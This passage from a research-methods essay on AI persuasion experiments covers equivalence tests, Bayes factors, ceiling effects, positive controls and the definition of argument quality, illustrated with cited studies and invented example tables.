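The equivalence test turns this comparison into a rule with a known error rate. Researchers test whether the effect is above −3 and, separately, whether it is below 3. Each test has a 5 percent chance of error when the true effect is exactly at its boundary. Researchers declare equivalence only if both tests succeed, which happens when the 90 percent confidence interval lies entirely between −3 and 3. The interval is 90 percent because each test leaves 5 percent at one end. Lakens also recommends testing for a difference from zero, which gives four possible outcomes. The table shows an invented example of each with a 3-point margin.

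| Estimated quality effect | 90% interval | 95% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1.1 to 2.1 | −1.5 to 2.5 | No detectable difference, and any difference is under 3 points |
| 1.2 | 0.4 to 2.0 | 0.2 to 2.2 | Quality matters, but by less than 3 points |
| 5.0 | 2.5 to 7.5 | 2.1 to 7.9 | Quality matters, perhaps by more than 3 points |
| 2.0 | −1.3 to 5.3 | −1.9 to 5.9 | Undecided |

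The estimates of 0.5 and 2.0 are both null results, but only the 0.5 estimate supports the claim that argument quality makes little difference. The estimate of 1.2 is inside the equivalence margin but still isn't zero, so people can misread that successful equivalence test as showing no effect.

Some studies are too small to pass the test, whatever their result. With 200 people per group and a standard deviation of 20, the 90 percent interval extends 3.3 points on either side of the estimate, so it can't fit inside a 3-point margin even if the estimate is zero. Researchers who care only whether better reasons help, and not whether they backfire, can test against the upper limit alone.

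The third method, the Bayes factor, compares how probable the data are if there is no difference with how probable they are if there is one. A Bayes factor of 6 in favour of no difference means that the data are six times as probable if there is no difference as they are if there is one. To calculate it, researchers have to specify in advance how large the difference would probably be if it existed. If they allow for very large differences, a small observed difference will fit that alternative badly, and the Bayes factor will readily favour no difference.

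The equivalence test and the Bayes factor can disagree about the same data. Harms and Lakens simulated a trial in which 664 patients with back pain either took a meditation class or waited. Pain fell by 1.9 millimetres more in the meditation group on a 100-millimetre scale, well inside a 9-millimetre margin, so the equivalence test succeeded. But the Bayes factor favoured no effect by only 2.95 to 1, which is barely worth mentioning by a common rule of thumb. The results differ because the equivalence test checked whether the effect was too small for patients to notice, while the Bayes factor compared how well the data fit no effect and an effect like that of other psychological treatments.

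When Costello and colleagues compared the full conversation with a single message in their conspiracy research, the Bayes factor favoured no difference by 2.1 to 1, yet their statistical model gave a 97 percent probability that the conversation worked better. The results differ because the model gives no special status to a difference of exactly zero, whereas the Bayes factor tests exactly zero against an alternative that allows for very large differences. To test whether a difference exceeds a margin, researchers can use a Bayes factor designed for that purpose, such as those in *Bayes factors for superiority, non-inferiority, and equivalence designs* (van Ravenzwaaij, Monden and colleagues, 2019).

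### Choosing the margin

An equivalence test is informative only if its margin is narrow enough. For argument quality, a natural margin is a share of the persuasive effect, because the claim at issue is that the AI persuades about equally well with poor reasons. The table shows what different shares require if the strong message has a persuasive effect of 10 points and the residual standard deviation is 20. The last column assumes that the true quality effect is zero. If it isn't, a study needs more people.

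| Share of the persuasive effect | Points | People per group to detect a difference this large (80% power) | People per group to show equivalence within this margin (80% power) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 5 | 250 | 270 |
| A quarter | 2.5 | 1,000 | 1,100 |
| A fifth | 2 | 1,570 | 1,710 |
| A tenth | 1 | 6,270 | 6,850 |

A margin of half the effect requires the fewest participants of any in the table, but it is too wide to support a claim that reasons hardly matter. If strong reasons moved people 10 points and weak ones moved them 6, the two versions would count as equivalent within 5 points in a large enough study, even though the weak reasons had reduced the AI's effect by 40 percent. A margin of a fifth or a tenth would fit the claim better.

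The persuasive effect is an estimate, so a margin defined as a share of it is uncertain too. If the effect could plausibly be from 6 to 14 points, a fifth of it could be from 1.2 to 2.8 points. Researchers can account for this by estimating the share directly and giving it an interval, as Costello and colleagues did for the share of the effect that each variation retained.

When researchers have no theoretical basis for choosing a margin, Lakens suggests using the smallest effect they have the resources to study. With 100 people per group, that is about 0.41 standard deviations, or 8.3 points in the example. If the strong version had a 10-point effect, the weak version could have a 2-point effect and still count as equivalent. Lakens acknowledges that with margins this wide, a study can rule out only very large effects.

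A researcher who repeats an earlier experiment can also set the margin at the effect size that the original study had only a 33 percent chance of detecting. A true effect below that margin would cast doubt on the original finding, but it could still be large enough to matter.

Researchers should set the margin before they see the data, because afterwards they can pick one that gives the answer they want. *Improving statistical reporting in psychology* recommends reporting the margin, the reason for it and the 90 percent interval alongside any claim of equivalence.

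### Two null results from the conspiracy study

In the first conspiracy study, neither the Concise instruction to keep answers short nor the Overt warning that the AI wanted to persuade made a detectable difference. Neither variation tested argument quality, but the same methods apply. Costello and colleagues report that each of their null contrasts had 80 percent power only for a difference of about 6 to 7 points, or 53 to 63 percent of the baseline effect. They had planned for 80 percent power to detect a halving of the effect. But only 1,290 of the 3,988 people who entered the study remained after exclusions, and most of those excluded were removed because they had named no conspiracy theory. Most groups were smaller than planned, and the power to detect a halving was 61 to 75 percent.

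The baseline conversation reduced belief by 10.9 points, so half of that effect is about 5.4 points. The table applies that margin to both variations.

| | Concise | Overt |
|---|---|---|
| Difference from baseline (points) | 2.69 | −1.79 |
| 95% credible interval | −1.49 to 6.90 | −6.11 to 2.48 |
| Largest loss in the interval, as a share of the baseline effect | 14% | 56% |
| One-sided test against losing half | Passes (p < 0.001) | Passes (p = 0.038) |
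| Two-sided equivalence test | Fails (p = 0.13) | Passes |
| Bayes factor for no difference | 4.37 | 6.52 |

Shorter answers almost certainly did not halve the effect, since the lower end of the interval is a loss of only 1.5 points. The two-sided equivalence test fails at the upper end, because shorter answers may have worked better by as much as 6.9 points. The data don't show that short and long answers are equivalent, but they do show that the AI can persuade well without long answers.

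The result for Overt is weaker, even though its Bayes factor is higher. Its 95 percent interval includes a loss of 6.1 points, more than half of the effect. The one-sided test still passes because it uses the lower end of a 90 percent interval, a loss of about 5.2 points. Costello and colleagues chose the margin after seeing the data and call it lenient. They estimate a 97 percent probability that Overt retained at least half of the effect, but only a 68 percent probability that it retained at least three quarters.

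They also note that the 10.9 points include some change that would have happened without persuasion. A rough correction is to subtract the 1.4-point fall in the second study's control group, which leaves about 9.5 points, and half of that is 4.7. With this stricter margin, the p-value for Overt rises to about 0.08 and it no longer passes the test.

The Bayes factors are just as fragile. Costello and colleagues modelled the alternative hypothesis as a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 20 points, which puts more than half the probability on differences larger than the entire baseline effect. With a standard deviation of 5 points, which is more realistic for a change in wording or length, the Bayes factors fall to about 1.3 for Concise and 1.9 for Overt, and neither favours "no difference" by much.

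The Overt group had 132 people. If disclosing the AI's aim makes no difference, a study would need about 670 people per group to have an 80 percent chance of ruling out a loss of a quarter of the baseline effect.

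## Was there room for a difference to appear?

A larger sample does not help if participants' answers have no room to differ. Suppose a large study finds that an AI's strong and weak messages both move readers by 10 points, with a narrow interval around the difference of zero. Readers may be indifferent to the quality of the reasons, but there are three other possible explanations. Readers may have reached the end of the response scale, so it could not record any further change. The weak message may have persuaded readers as much as any message could. Or the weak message may have contained reasons good enough to persuade a sensible person. The difference will also be zero if neither message persuades anyone.

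### When the scale runs out

A ceiling effect is the shrinking of a difference because answers are already near the upper limit of the scale. On a scale from 1 to 7, imagine that readers' true opinions average 7.0 after the strong message and 6.5 after the weak one, with a standard deviation of 1.2 in both groups. Half of the people who read the strong message would like to answer above 7, but they can only tick 7. If opinions follow a bell curve and every opinion above 7 becomes a 7, the researchers will see this:

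| | Strong | Weak | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| True average | 7.0 | 6.5 | 0.5 |
| Average of the answers | 6.52 | 6.23 | 0.29 |
| Standard deviation of the answers | 0.70 | 0.86 | – |
| Share of people answering 7 | 50% | 34% | – |

The strong group's average falls further because more of its members are above the limit.

The ceiling also reduces statistical power, but by less than the smaller difference alone would suggest. Without a ceiling, the study would need about 90 people per group for 80 percent power. Putting the smaller difference of 0.29 into the formula with the original standard deviation of 1.2 gives about 270. But the ceiling also shrinks the standard deviations, and using those smaller values gives about 115. That figure is approximate because the answers no longer follow a bell curve. A safer method is to simulate the study by generating opinions, capping them at 7,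 and running the planned test, then repeating this thousands of times to see how often the test detects the difference.

Ceiling and floor effects are a bigger problem for equivalence tests. Suppose the researchers set a margin of 0.4 points and recruit 400 people per group. A typical 90 percent interval would run from 0.20 to 0.38, so they would conclude that the quality effect is below 0.4 when it is really 0.5. Recruiting more people would make them more confident in this wrong conclusion. Šimkovic and Träuble (2019), in *Robustness of statistical methods*, found the same problem in simulations. When a ceiling or floor pulled the estimated difference towards zero, equivalence tests tended to support "no difference". The Bayesian test they tried increasingly favoured "no difference" as the ceiling or floor became more severe, even when the confidence intervals were very wide.

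A ceiling can also make equal averages look different. Wang and Li (2025), in *Tobit modeling for dependent-sample t-tests and moderated regression*, simulated 100 people taking a test twice. The true average was the same both times, but the second scores were 1.5 times as spread out. An ordinary significance test wrongly found a change 18 percent of the time when 10 percent of the first scores were at the maximum, and 46 percent of the time when 30 percent were. This happens because a ceiling lowers the average more when scores are more spread out. A weak message that divides its readers more than a strong one does could therefore look less persuasive even if the true averages were equal.

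### How to tell whether the scale is to blame

The simplest check is to report what share of each group gave the highest answer. If the share is large, researchers can use a Tobit model. On a 7-point scale, the model uses answers below 7 as given, but treats a 7 as showing only that the person's true opinion is at least 7. It uses the distribution of the other answers to estimate how far above 7 those people are.

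Wang and Li applied both an ordinary analysis and a Tobit model to real data from 96 young adults who had to remember 12 words. On the two occasions they compared, 33 and 42 percent of participants remembered all 12. The estimated improvement was 0.18 words (p = 0.094) with the ordinary analysis and 0.38 words (p = 0.045) with the Tobit model.

The larger estimate assumes that true scores follow a bell curve and that people at the limit would have gone further on a longer scale. These assumptions cannot be fully tested with the data. *Analysis of change in patient-reported outcome measures with floor and ceiling effects* warns that a basic Tobit model does not fix an analysis of before-and-after changes, and recommends choosing a measure without a ceiling.

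Many AI persuasion studies use a slider from 0 to 100, where a ceiling can be harder to spot because people may move in smaller and smaller steps as they approach 100 without reaching it. If ratings follow a logit curve, one of those Šimkovic and Träuble consider, moving someone from 90 to 95 takes as much persuasion as moving them from 50 to 68. A Tobit model would miss this because hardly anyone is at exactly 100. Analysing the ratings on the logit scale would help, but only if people use the slider that way.

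If the top of the attitude scale is limiting the quality effect, the effect should be smaller among people who started near the top than among those who started lower. Testing this interaction requires many participants and a rating from before the message. The same pattern could also appear because people who already agree with a message may not bother to scrutinise it.

It is better to recruit people whose scores have room to change. Costello and colleagues kept only people who started in the upper half of the scale, so every participant's score could fall by at least 50 points. In *Human–Generative AI Interactions and Their Effects on Beliefs About Health Issues*, by Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), conversations with ChatGPT did not change misconceptions about climate change. The researchers suggest this may be because participants had few misconceptions to begin with.

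Researchers can easily blame a ceiling effect for a disappointing result. In 2008 the psychologist Simone Schnall reported that people judged moral transgressions less harshly after seeing words related to cleanliness. When a replication found no difference, she attributed this to a ceiling effect because more participants had given the harshest rating than in her own study. In the reanalyses that Šimkovic and Träuble list, a Tobit model still showed no significant effect, and a simulation suggested that the replication had 70 to 84 percent power despite the ceiling. Tal Yarkoni argued in *There is no ceiling effect in Johnson, Cheung, & Donnellan (2014)* that Schnall's data contradicted her explanation. Researchers can avoid such disputes by deciding in advance how many answers at the top of the scale would make a null result uninterpretable.

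### When readers will go no further

Readers can also have a limit on how far one message will move them, well inside the ends of the scale. Someone who starts at 50 on a congestion charge might be willing to go to 60 after reading a single message from a stranger, and no higher, however good the message is. If the weak message already gets her to 60, the strong one can't move her further. Checks for a scale ceiling will miss this limit because nobody is bunched at 100, and a Tobit model won't help because 60 is her true opinion.

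A ceiling effect is hard to distinguish from indifference to reasons, because in both cases the two messages beat the control group by the same amount. But people at a ceiling do respond to reasons. A person who takes an umbrella because the forecast says rain will not take a second one when she sees dark clouds, but she would have left the first at home if the forecast had been dry.

Researchers can test whether people could have been persuaded further by using a longer conversation or a much better message. If that moves people further, they had not reached their limit. In the second conspiracy study, a full conversation reduced belief more than one tailored message did, so the single message probably left some room for further persuasion.

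### When neither message persuades

With a control group, researchers can also detect the opposite problem, where neither message persuades people. The GPT-4 texts that Dalmiere and colleagues tested persuaded no more than neutral ones. If researchers found no quality effect between texts like these, they would learn nothing about how an AI persuades, because neither text had persuaded people.

*Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* shows one way to avoid this. A label can't reduce the effect of a message that has none, so the researchers chose four policies on which people were unlikely to have firm views, such as paying college athletes. Support moved by 9.74 points on average. This choice has a drawback for an argument-quality experiment, because people with no firm view may be easily moved by almost any relevant reason, including the ones in the weak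 message.

### Weak versions that are too good

Petty and colleagues used a pretest to help choose their weak arguments, but a researcher who just asks a language model for a weak argument may get a stronger one than intended. The model can leave out its best evidence and still write clearly, stay on topic and give a reason that a fair-minded reader would accept as valid, if limited.

There is little direct evidence for this, but several findings suggest it. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a model to make up information, its accuracy hardly fell. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) reports that AI-written messages were longer and more complex than those of people with an incentive to persuade, and a message can be long and complex even if its reasons are bad. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*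 (2026), AI persuaders won people over in 82 percent of first trials when they were right and 60 percent when they were wrong. The AI was arguing for different conclusions in the two cases, so the gap isn't an effect of argument quality, but the 60 percent figure shows how well a model can argue for a wrong answer.

Ratings of vaccination arguments show how narrow a contrast can be. Beckmann, Link and Bachl (2025), in *ChatGPT, is the influenza vaccination useful?*, showed 294 people in Germany eight short texts in favour of the flu vaccine, four from health institutions and four from an early version of ChatGPT, without saying which were which. Participants rated each text's strength from 1 to 5. The expert texts averaged 3.59 and the ChatGPT texts 3.35, a gap of 0.24 points, or about 0.3 standard deviations. The gap was statistically significant because every participant rated all eight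 texts, but it was still small. It also varied by theme:

| Theme | Experts | ChatGPT | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection against serious illness | 3.68 | 3.69 | −0.01 |
| Protection of the community | 3.55 | 3.24 | 0.31 |
| Protection of the healthcare system | 3.39 | 3.38 | 0.01 |
| Reduction of individual risk | 3.70 | 3.11 | 0.59 |

Beckmann and colleagues weren't trying to produce weak arguments, and even the lowest-rated text scored above the midpoint of the scale. A researcher who used the expert texts as the strong version and the ChatGPT texts as the weak one would therefore be comparing two sets of fairly good arguments.

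### What happens when good and poor reasons are mixed

Whether weak arguments are rated above or below the midpoint of the scale may matter, judging by four experiments in *The paradox of argument strength* (Obermaier and Koch, 2024). The experiments tested whether adding further arguments to one strong argument makes a message more or less persuasive. In the first, participants read a post by a local politician who wanted to renovate a cultural centre. His strong argument was that new heating and insulation would save energy and reduce air pollution. The three arguments meant to be weak were an extra window, friendlier lighting in the foyer and the repair of broken terrace tiles. Adding them made the post more persuasive. Participants had rated them at about 3.2 out of 5, and repairing broken tiles is a modest but real reason to renovate a building.

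In the second experiment, the strong argument for rebuilding a railway line was that passengers would save 30 minutes. The weak arguments were fewer curves, less noise and less vibration, which participants rated at 2.8. This time, adding the weak arguments made the case less persuasive. Obermaier and Koch then repeated the test with clearly weak arguments for renovating a swimming pool, and with weak and moderate arguments for a medical check-up. One of the weak arguments for the check-up was that it would be a break from the daily routine.

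The table orders all five comparisons by how strong people thought the added arguments were. The intervals are calculated from the published averages and standard deviations.

| Topic | Rated strength of the added arguments (1–5) | Attitude, strong argument alone (1–5) | Attitude with additions | Change | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check-up, weak additions | 1.6 | 3.56 | 3.11 | −0.45 | −0.87 to −0.03 |
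| Swimming pool | 2.3 | 4.32 | 4.04 | −0.28 | −0.54 to −0.02 |
| Railway | 2.8 | 3.75 | 3.47 | −0.28 | −0.59 to 0.03 |
| Cultural centre | 3.2 | 3.88 | 4.22 | +0.34 | 0.05 to 0.63 |
| Check-up, moderate additions | 3.4 | 3.56 | 4.07 | +0.51 | 0.10 to 0.92 |

Adding arguments rated below the midpoint of 3 reduced persuasion, and adding arguments rated above it increased it. Each result is uncertain on its own. The groups had between 36 and 62 people, Obermaier and Koch used one-tailed tests, and the railway interval includes zero. The three negative results are more convincing together, averaging −0.31, with an interval from −0.49 to −0.13. The weak arguments always came before the strong one, and the topics mattered little to participants, so the pattern may not hold for other orders or for issues people care about.

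The negative results are themselves evidence that readers notice quality. Someone who merely counted arguments would have found four more persuasive than one.

Messages that mix strong and weak arguments are a particular problem in AI research because a single conversation can contain more than 20 claims. If readers add up the decent reasons, a weak version that contains a few may persuade almost as well as the strong one. If poor reasons make good ones less persuasive, a strong version that also contains poor ones will lose some of its advantage. Both would shrink the quality effect, so researchers need to check the individual arguments in each version as well as the overall impression it makes.

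The first two experiments also tested the weak arguments alone, and their results give a rough estimate of how much a small difference in argument strength affects attitudes. Attitudes differed by about 0.4 points per point of rated strength for the cultural centre and 0.8 for the railway. At those rates, the 0.24-point gap between the expert and ChatGPT texts would change attitudes by 0.1 to 0.2 points, which would take somewhere between 400 and 1,400 people per group to detect.

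### More than two levels, and a pair that is known to differ

One remedy is to test three or more levels of argument quality, including one that is plainly bad. The pattern across levels can distinguish between explanations that look identical when only two levels are tested. The table gives invented persuasive effects, in points, for four versions of a message.

| Very poor | Poor | Good | Very good | Likely explanation |
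|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 8 | 11 | Readers respond to quality throughout |
| 1 | 9 | 9 | 14 | The poor and good versions were too alike |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | Poor reasons were enough to take readers to their limit |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | Readers are indifferent to quality, or the scale has run out |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Nothing persuades on this topic |

A study that included only the poor and good versions would find a difference only in the first row. The weakest arguments need to be chosen with care, because a study that uses irrelevant text for them may show only that people notice when a message is off topic. Obermaier and Koch suspect that readers found their weakest arguments for the check-up irrelevant.

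The other remedy is a positive control, a pair of messages already known to differ in persuasive effect. If this pair produces a difference and the AI's strong and weak messages do not, the participants and the measure were at least capable of showing a difference. If neither pair produces a difference, the null result for the AI's messages is only weak evidence that argument quality had no effect.

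The railway arguments are a candidate. People who read only the strong argument averaged 3.75, and those who read only the three weak ones averaged 2.70. Even if the difference were half as large in a new study, about 50 people per group would give 80 percent power to detect it. But these results come from one experiment with 57 people per version, so researchers should replicate them before relying on them.

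A study that passes an easy positive control, such as detecting a difference of a whole point on a five-point scale, may still miss the smaller difference expected from an AI's messages. Finding a difference between arguments about a little-known railway also doesn't rule out a ceiling effect for arguments about vaccination. The most useful control would be a pair of messages that argue for the same conclusion as the AI's, are measured on the same response scale, and are known to differ in effect by about as much as the researchers hope to detect.

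## Did the strong and weak arguments really differ in quality?

One message can persuade more than another without containing better arguments. It might be funnier, for example, or promise readers something they want. Before researchers conclude that people ignored the quality of an AI's reasons, they have to show that one version's reasons were better than the other's. Whether they have shown this depends on what they mean by a strong argument.

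### Strong arguments as arguments that evoke favourable thoughts

Petty and Cacioppo gave the usual definition of argument quality in their 1986 book *Communication and Persuasion*. A message is strong if people have mostly favourable thoughts when researchers ask them to think about it, and weak if they have mostly unfavourable ones. O'Keefe (2003), in *Message Properties, Mediating States, and Manipulation Checks*, describes the pretest for this definition. One group of people rates a pool of arguments for persuasiveness. The researchers build one message from high-rated arguments and another from low-rated ones, and a second group lists the thoughts they have as they receive the messages. If the first message evokes mostly favourable thoughts and the second mostly unfavourable ones, the researchers can use the pair in the main experiment.

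Petty and Cacioppo acknowledged that they had not addressed what makes some arguments cogent and others specious. In slides published by the National Cancer Institute (2020), Petty suggests that people ask whether information is relevant and valid for judging a proposal, and also whether it points to good consequences for themselves. A student might therefore think favourably of the claim that an exam raises starting salaries simply because she wants a higher salary, even if the evidence is thin. An appeal to a prejudice that most of the pretest group shared could also count as a strong argument.

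### How the definition becomes circular

Suppose researchers use this definition to test whether people who think carefully respond to argument quality:

1. In a pretest, people think carefully about some arguments. The researchers call the ones that evoke favourable thoughts strong and the ones that evoke unfavourable thoughts weak.
2. In the main experiment, other people read the strong or the weak arguments under conditions meant to make them think carefully.
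3. If the strong version persuades more, the researchers conclude that careful thinkers respond to argument quality.
4. If it doesn't, they conclude that the arguments weren't really strong and weak for these people, or that these people weren't really thinking.

Neither outcome would disprove the prediction. O'Keefe made this objection in 1990, in a passage that *A Normative And Empirical Approach To Petty And Cacioppo's 'Strong' And 'Weak' Arguments* (2002) quotes. He said that reporting step 3 as a discovery was like reporting that "Bachelors have been found to be unmarried".

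Participants in the pretest list their thoughts about the arguments, while the main experiment measures attitudes in different people, so the strong arguments could still fail to persuade. But if they succeed, the researchers have learned only that arguments that appealed to one sample also persuade another. They learn even less if they skip the thought-listing and sort arguments only by how persuasive people rate them.

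Step 4 is the bigger problem for research on AI persuasion, because anyone who believes that an AI persuades through its reasons can dismiss every null result as a failed manipulation. Researchers can prevent this by deciding in advance how to test whether the arguments differ in quality, using a measure other than how persuasive people find them.

### A property of the message or a state of the reader

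In his 2003 article, O'Keefe traces the problem to a confusion between what is in a message and what the message does to people. He imagines a researcher who compares a long message with a short one and then asks participants how long the message seemed. Even if they noticed no difference, the messages would still differ in length, because length is a property of the message and doesn't depend on how readers perceive it.

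Favourable thoughts, like attitudes, are a state of the reader. An experiment that uses them to define argument quality tests whether messages that produce favourable thoughts also change attitudes. A campaigner would learn from the results to choose arguments people react well to, but not what such arguments look like.

O'Keefe recommends defining the difference between strong and weak arguments by the content of the messages. Researchers can still ask readers to rate the arguments, but they should treat the ratings as a possible step between message and attitude, and report how the ratings relate to attitudes. They can then distinguish two kinds of null result. If the reasons differ by the stated standard but readers rate them equally, readers may not have noticed the difference. If readers rate the strong version higher but both versions persuade equally, readers seem to have noticed the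 difference without it affecting their attitudes. The second result is better evidence that the AI's persuasiveness didn't depend on the quality of its reasons.

O'Keefe admits that message and response are hard to separate completely, because what a message means depends partly on who reads it. Some aspects of quality, such as relevance, also depend partly on the reader. For example, a student may find a statistic about Duke University relevant only if she thinks her own university is similar.

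### A check that passed when the arguments were identical

One experiment shows how misleading a persuasiveness rating can be. Blankenship, Machacek and Standefer (2023), in *Resistance strategies and attitude certainty in persuasion*, gave 241 students who favoured drug tests for welfare recipients three arguments against the tests. Everyone read the same text, but the researchers told half of the students that these were the strongest reasons and the other half that they were the weakest. After reporting their attitudes, the students rated how persuasive the arguments were from 1 to 9 as a manipulation check.

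Students who expected strong arguments rated them 5.05 on average, and those who expected weak ones rated them 4.45 (p = 0.03). In a second experiment, 287 students read four arguments for a programme in which students would work for their university. The average ratings were 4.61 and 3.85 (p = 0.006). The check passed in both experiments, although both groups read the same arguments. The labels made no detectable difference to attitudes in either experiment.

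Blankenship and colleagues were studying how certain people feel after resisting a message, and they say clearly that they varied only perceived quality. If an AI study had the same check and the same results, but its strong and weak versions looked different, researchers could easily conclude that readers had recognised the better reasons and ignored them, even though the strong version might not have contained better reasons.

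The students' listed thoughts were a better guide. In the first experiment, a research assistant who didn't know which label each student had seen coded every thought as for, against or neutral. In the second, students coded their own thoughts. In neither experiment did the thoughts differ detectably between the labels. By Petty and Cacioppo's definition, then, there was no sign that the arguments differed in quality, and in fact they did not.

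In a large study, a manipulation check can also pass when the difference is trivial, so researchers should report the size of the difference as well as its p-value. In these two experiments, the difference was about 0.3 standard deviations.

### When persuasion raises the rating

People may also rate an argument highly because they agree with its conclusion. O'Keefe notes that, other things being equal, people think favourably of messages that support their existing views. Random assignment keeps prior agreement from systematically favouring the strong version, but a real difference in quality can still be hard to see if supporters rate every argument highly.

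Persuasion during the experiment is harder to deal with because it happens after randomisation. Suppose the strong version persuades more because of its friendlier tone. Its readers may then rate its arguments higher because they were persuaded, so the check may pass even if the arguments are no better.

Researchers can also make the opposite mistake and throw out a null result that they should have taken seriously. Suppose the strong version has much better evidence, but both versions persuade equally because readers pay no attention to evidence. If readers' ratings of argument quality follow their attitudes, they will rate the two versions equally too, and the researchers will wrongly conclude that their manipulation failed.

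*Does perceived message effectiveness cause persuasion or vice versa* analysed two data sets on messages designed to frighten people, with 202 and 204 participants. The results favoured the view that perceived effectiveness leads to persuasion rather than the reverse. However, the researchers measured both at about the same time, so they had to infer the order from patterns of correlation. Even if perceived effectiveness does lead to persuasion, persuasion could also affect perceived effectiveness.

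Changing the order of the questions only partly helps. If participants rate the arguments after reporting their attitudes, as in Blankenship and colleagues' experiments, they may choose ratings that fit those attitudes. If they rate the arguments first, the task may make them examine the reasons more closely than usual, which could create a quality effect that ordinary readers wouldn't show. In either case, the message may have persuaded them before they reach the first question.

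Having separate people rate the arguments is safer. These raters should come from the same population as the participants, include supporters and opponents of the conclusion, and not know which version is meant to be strong. They could also be persuaded by what they read, so specific questions are better than general ones. Raters' opinions of the policy are less likely to affect their answers to "Does this evidence concern the policy?" than to "How persuasive is this?"

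### Do highly rated messages persuade more?

Researchers could use ratings to choose pairs of messages that differ in effect if the ratings predicted persuasion well. *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages*, a 2007 meta-analysis by Dillard and colleagues, combined 40 estimates and found a correlation of 0.41 between perceived effectiveness and attitude, after correcting for measurement error. Perceived effectiveness therefore accounts for about a sixth of the variation in attitudes (0.41² ≈ 0.17). Dillard and colleagues saw the correlation as support for using such ratings to plan campaigns.

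Correlations of this kind show that people who rate a message highly tend to agree with it. O'Keefe (2019), in *Message Pretesting Using Perceived Persuasiveness Measures*, argues that they can't show which of two messages will persuade more. The table gives an invented example in which three people read message A and three others read message B.

| | First reader | Second reader | Third reader | Average |
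|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message A, rating (1–9) | 3 | 6 | 9 | 6 |
| Message A, attitude change (points) | 2 | 8 | 14 | 8 |
| Message B, rating (1–9) | 2 | 5 | 8 | 5 |
| Message B, attitude change (points) | 4 | 10 | 16 | 10 |

Across the six readers, the correlation between rating and attitude change is 0.92, yet message A has the higher average rating and message B persuades more. A researcher who used ratings to choose the strong version would choose the wrong message. To learn whether higher-rated messages are more persuasive, researchers have to compare average ratings with average persuasive effects across many messages. *Message-level Claims Require Message-level Data Analyses* says that drawing conclusions about messages from correlations across readers is a common mistake in communication research generally.

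Readers can think better of a message's writer without being detectably more persuaded. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025) compared AI and human messages in favour of a public smoking ban and an assault weapons ban. Participants rated the writers of the AI messages as more logical and better informed than the writers of the human ones, although hardly anyone suspected that an AI had written them. On a 0 to 100 scale, the AI messages raised support for the smoking ban by 0.26 points more than the human messages did (95 percent interval −1.60 to 2.12) and for the weapons ban by 0.52 points less (−1.74 to 0.70).

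This evidence is limited. Participants rated the authors rather than the arguments. They thought the human authors told more stories and were more distinctive, and these qualities may have made up for weaker logic. The intervals are also wide compared with the AI messages' persuasive effects of 3.6 and 1.8 points.

Persuasiveness ratings are also hard to interpret because people can mean different things by "persuasive." *The perceived effectiveness of persuasive messages* reports that such ratings combine two judgments, one about the message's overall impact and one about its specific attributes. Blankenship and colleagues asked a question closer to the one about impact, so a reader could reasonably answer 8 for an argument she considers poor if she thinks it would persuade other people.

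Researchers sometimes treat perceived and actual persuasion as the same outcome. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined 12 estimates of how AI persuaders compare with human ones and found almost no difference overall. Two of the estimates, from a study of vaccination messages, measured perceived effectiveness but were classified as "attitude". They cover about 7 percent of the 17,422 participants. Hölbling and colleagues used perceived effectiveness only when a study had no measure closer to a change in belief or behaviour, and they warn that it may overstate persuasion. Mixing the two outcomes could distort a meta-analysis of argument quality more, because readers may rate good arguments above poor ones without being any more persuaded by them.

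### The defence that argument quality is only a tool

Petty's answer to the charge of circularity, written with Duane Wegener in 1999, is that researchers vary argument quality simply to measure how much people think about a message. Areni (2003), in *The Effects of Structural and Grammatical Variables on Persuasion*, calls this using argument quality as a methodological tool and criticises researchers for giving the concept so little content of its own.

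The defence is reasonable for Petty and Wegener's purpose, which was to measure how much people think about a message. A nurse can use a mercury thermometer without knowing why mercury expands. Similarly, researchers can use a pair of messages to measure thinking if the gap in persuasiveness between them reliably widens as people think more. They can check this by changing how much people think, for example by distracting them. The definition becomes circular when researchers use the same pair to explain why some arguments persuade. O'Keefe accepts that the definition was meant for measuring thinking but says it still gets in the way of understanding persuasion.

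Comparing strong and weak arguments can't support the claim that an AI bypassed people's reason. If a well-tested pair produces a null result, and the experiment had enough statistical power and room for a difference, readers probably thought little about the messages. But researchers chose the arguments in the pretest for the thoughts they evoked, not for their evidence or logic, so the null result doesn't show that good and bad evidence would have persuaded readers equally.

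### Standards that don't depend on persuasion

To test whether the strong and weak arguments differed in quality, researchers need a standard that doesn't depend on whether people find an argument persuasive. They can ask whether an argument's claims are true, relevant to its conclusion and sufficient to support it. Participants can rarely check facts during an experiment, but they can often judge relevance and sufficiency from the text.

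*The Importance and Use of Normative Criteria to Manipulate Argument Quality*, by Hoeken and colleagues, shows how much the meaning of "weak" has varied without such a standard. In the published studies they examined, some weak arguments named benefits that were less attractive than those in the strong version. Others named consequences that didn't matter to participants, and some named harmful consequences, which made them arguments against the proposal. A quality effect in the last case may show only that people can tell a reason for a proposal from a reason against it.

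In the 2002 paper that quotes O'Keefe's joke about bachelors, two judges assessed 18 of Petty and Cacioppo's arguments for a graduation exam, nine strong and nine weak. The judges, one of them a lecturer in argumentation, broke each argument into steps and asked a standard set of critical questions about them. For example, one strong argument was that grades had risen by 31 percent at Duke University after it introduced the exam, compared with 8 percent at similar universities, because students worked harder and staff taught better. The judges asked whether anything else could explain the rise and decided that something could.

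They sorted the questions into those about probability (would the exam really have this consequence?) and desirability (would the consequence be good?). The table shows what share of all answers counted for or against the arguments. The rest were neutral.

| Answers | Strong arguments | Weak arguments |
|---|---|---|
| In the argument's favour, all questions | 89.7% | 71.4% |
| Against it, all questions | 3.1% | 25.3% |
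| In its favour, probability | 54.8% | 35.3% |
| Against it, probability | 3.0% | 14.6% |
| In its favour, desirability | 34.8% | 36.1% |
| Against it, desirability | 0% | 10.7% |

The strong arguments were better by this independent standard, so the flaw in Petty and Cacioppo's definition didn't ruin their materials. The paper doesn't report whether the judges knew which arguments were supposed to be strong. Knowing this could have influenced their answers.

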